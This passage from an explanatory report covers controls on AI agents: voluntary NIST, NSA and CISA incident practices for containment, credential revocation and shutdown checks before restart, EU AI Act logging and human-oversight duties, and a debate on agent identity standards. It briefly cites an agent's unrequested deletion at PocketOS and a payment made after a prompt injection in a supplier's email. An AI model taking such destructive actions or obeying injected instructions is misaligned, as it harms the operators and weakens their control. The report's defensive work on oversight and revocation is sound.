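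The practices concern significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. The PocketOS deletion would probably qualify. A payment the agent made because of an instruction in a supplier's email would not, since the three agencies treat prompt injection as a form of instruction. Acme's revocation plan has to cover both kinds of action.

According to the Russian report *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), organizations should revoke credentials during an incident and test in advance how they will return to normal operation. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that, before restarting an agent, they should confirm that monitoring, logging, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. Acme can run the same checks before it restores a grant.

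#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law, but the three articles most relevant here apply only to high-risk AI systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output and stop them. Article 19 requires providers to retain the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

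According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. The high-risk requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Acme's deployment agent would not normally count as high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants would. The three articles set no limit on token lifetimes or revocation times, but a revocation drill would help a company show that people can stop its system. Other laws, such as those on data protection and payments, may already apply to an agent however the Act classifies it.

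| Source | Main request | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's ten tenets | Separate identities and limited, revocable access | Voluntary |
| ISACA's four questions | Evidence of delegation, tools, actual use and ownership | Professional advice |
| AWS's testing guidance | Isolated tests with their own credentials | Supplier's advice |
| The six agencies' guidance | Narrow access, low-risk tasks and gradual deployment | Recommendations |
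| *Key Practices* from NIST, NSA and CISA | Containment, shutdown and checks before restart | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 19 | Automatic logs, human oversight and log retention | Binding law for high-risk systems; duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |

### Do agents need new identity standards?

In its August post, NIST argued for building on existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE, but accepted that they will have to evolve. Ryan Galluzzo of NIST later said that some people favor an evolutionary approach and others a revolutionary one, with the evolutionary camp larger, according to Biometric Update's report from a conference.

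Critics point out that traditional identity systems assume long-lived human accounts. Agents, by contrast, may exist briefly, update themselves and act for many users at once, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that people expect fine-grained results from an identity infrastructure that is still maturing. Companies therefore need better systems, but not necessarily new standards. SPIFFE already issues short-lived identities to programs, and Rich Authorization Requests can specify permission for a single payment.

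NIST's argument is convincing within a single company. The PocketOS token was a long-lived credential with far too much access, and the audit at Maiti's healthcare company found keys in readable files. Existing methods address both problems, so a company that has not adopted them has little reason to wait for new ones.

The case for change is stronger when agents from different companies work together. A representative of Hushmesh, which is developing an alternative, argued in a comment below NIST's post that each company then has to trust the other's infrastructure, staff and key management. Each agent added to a chain adds more of these dependencies, and the recipient cannot check them from a valid token. Hushmesh proposes cryptographic links that would make them verifiable. The problem is real, but the comment contains no evidence that the solution works at scale.

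Another commenter objected that permissions do not control what an agent does with its access, but a new identity standard would not solve that either.

A comparison could settle part of the dispute. SpruceID, a digital identity company, has asked for a demonstration comparing OAuth delegation with capability-based credentials, which themselves state what the holder may do. A recipient can often check such a credential without contacting its issuer, which helps when the two belong to different companies. But the recipient may then miss a withdrawal, as a service can with a 15-minute token, so the comparison should include a revocation drill.
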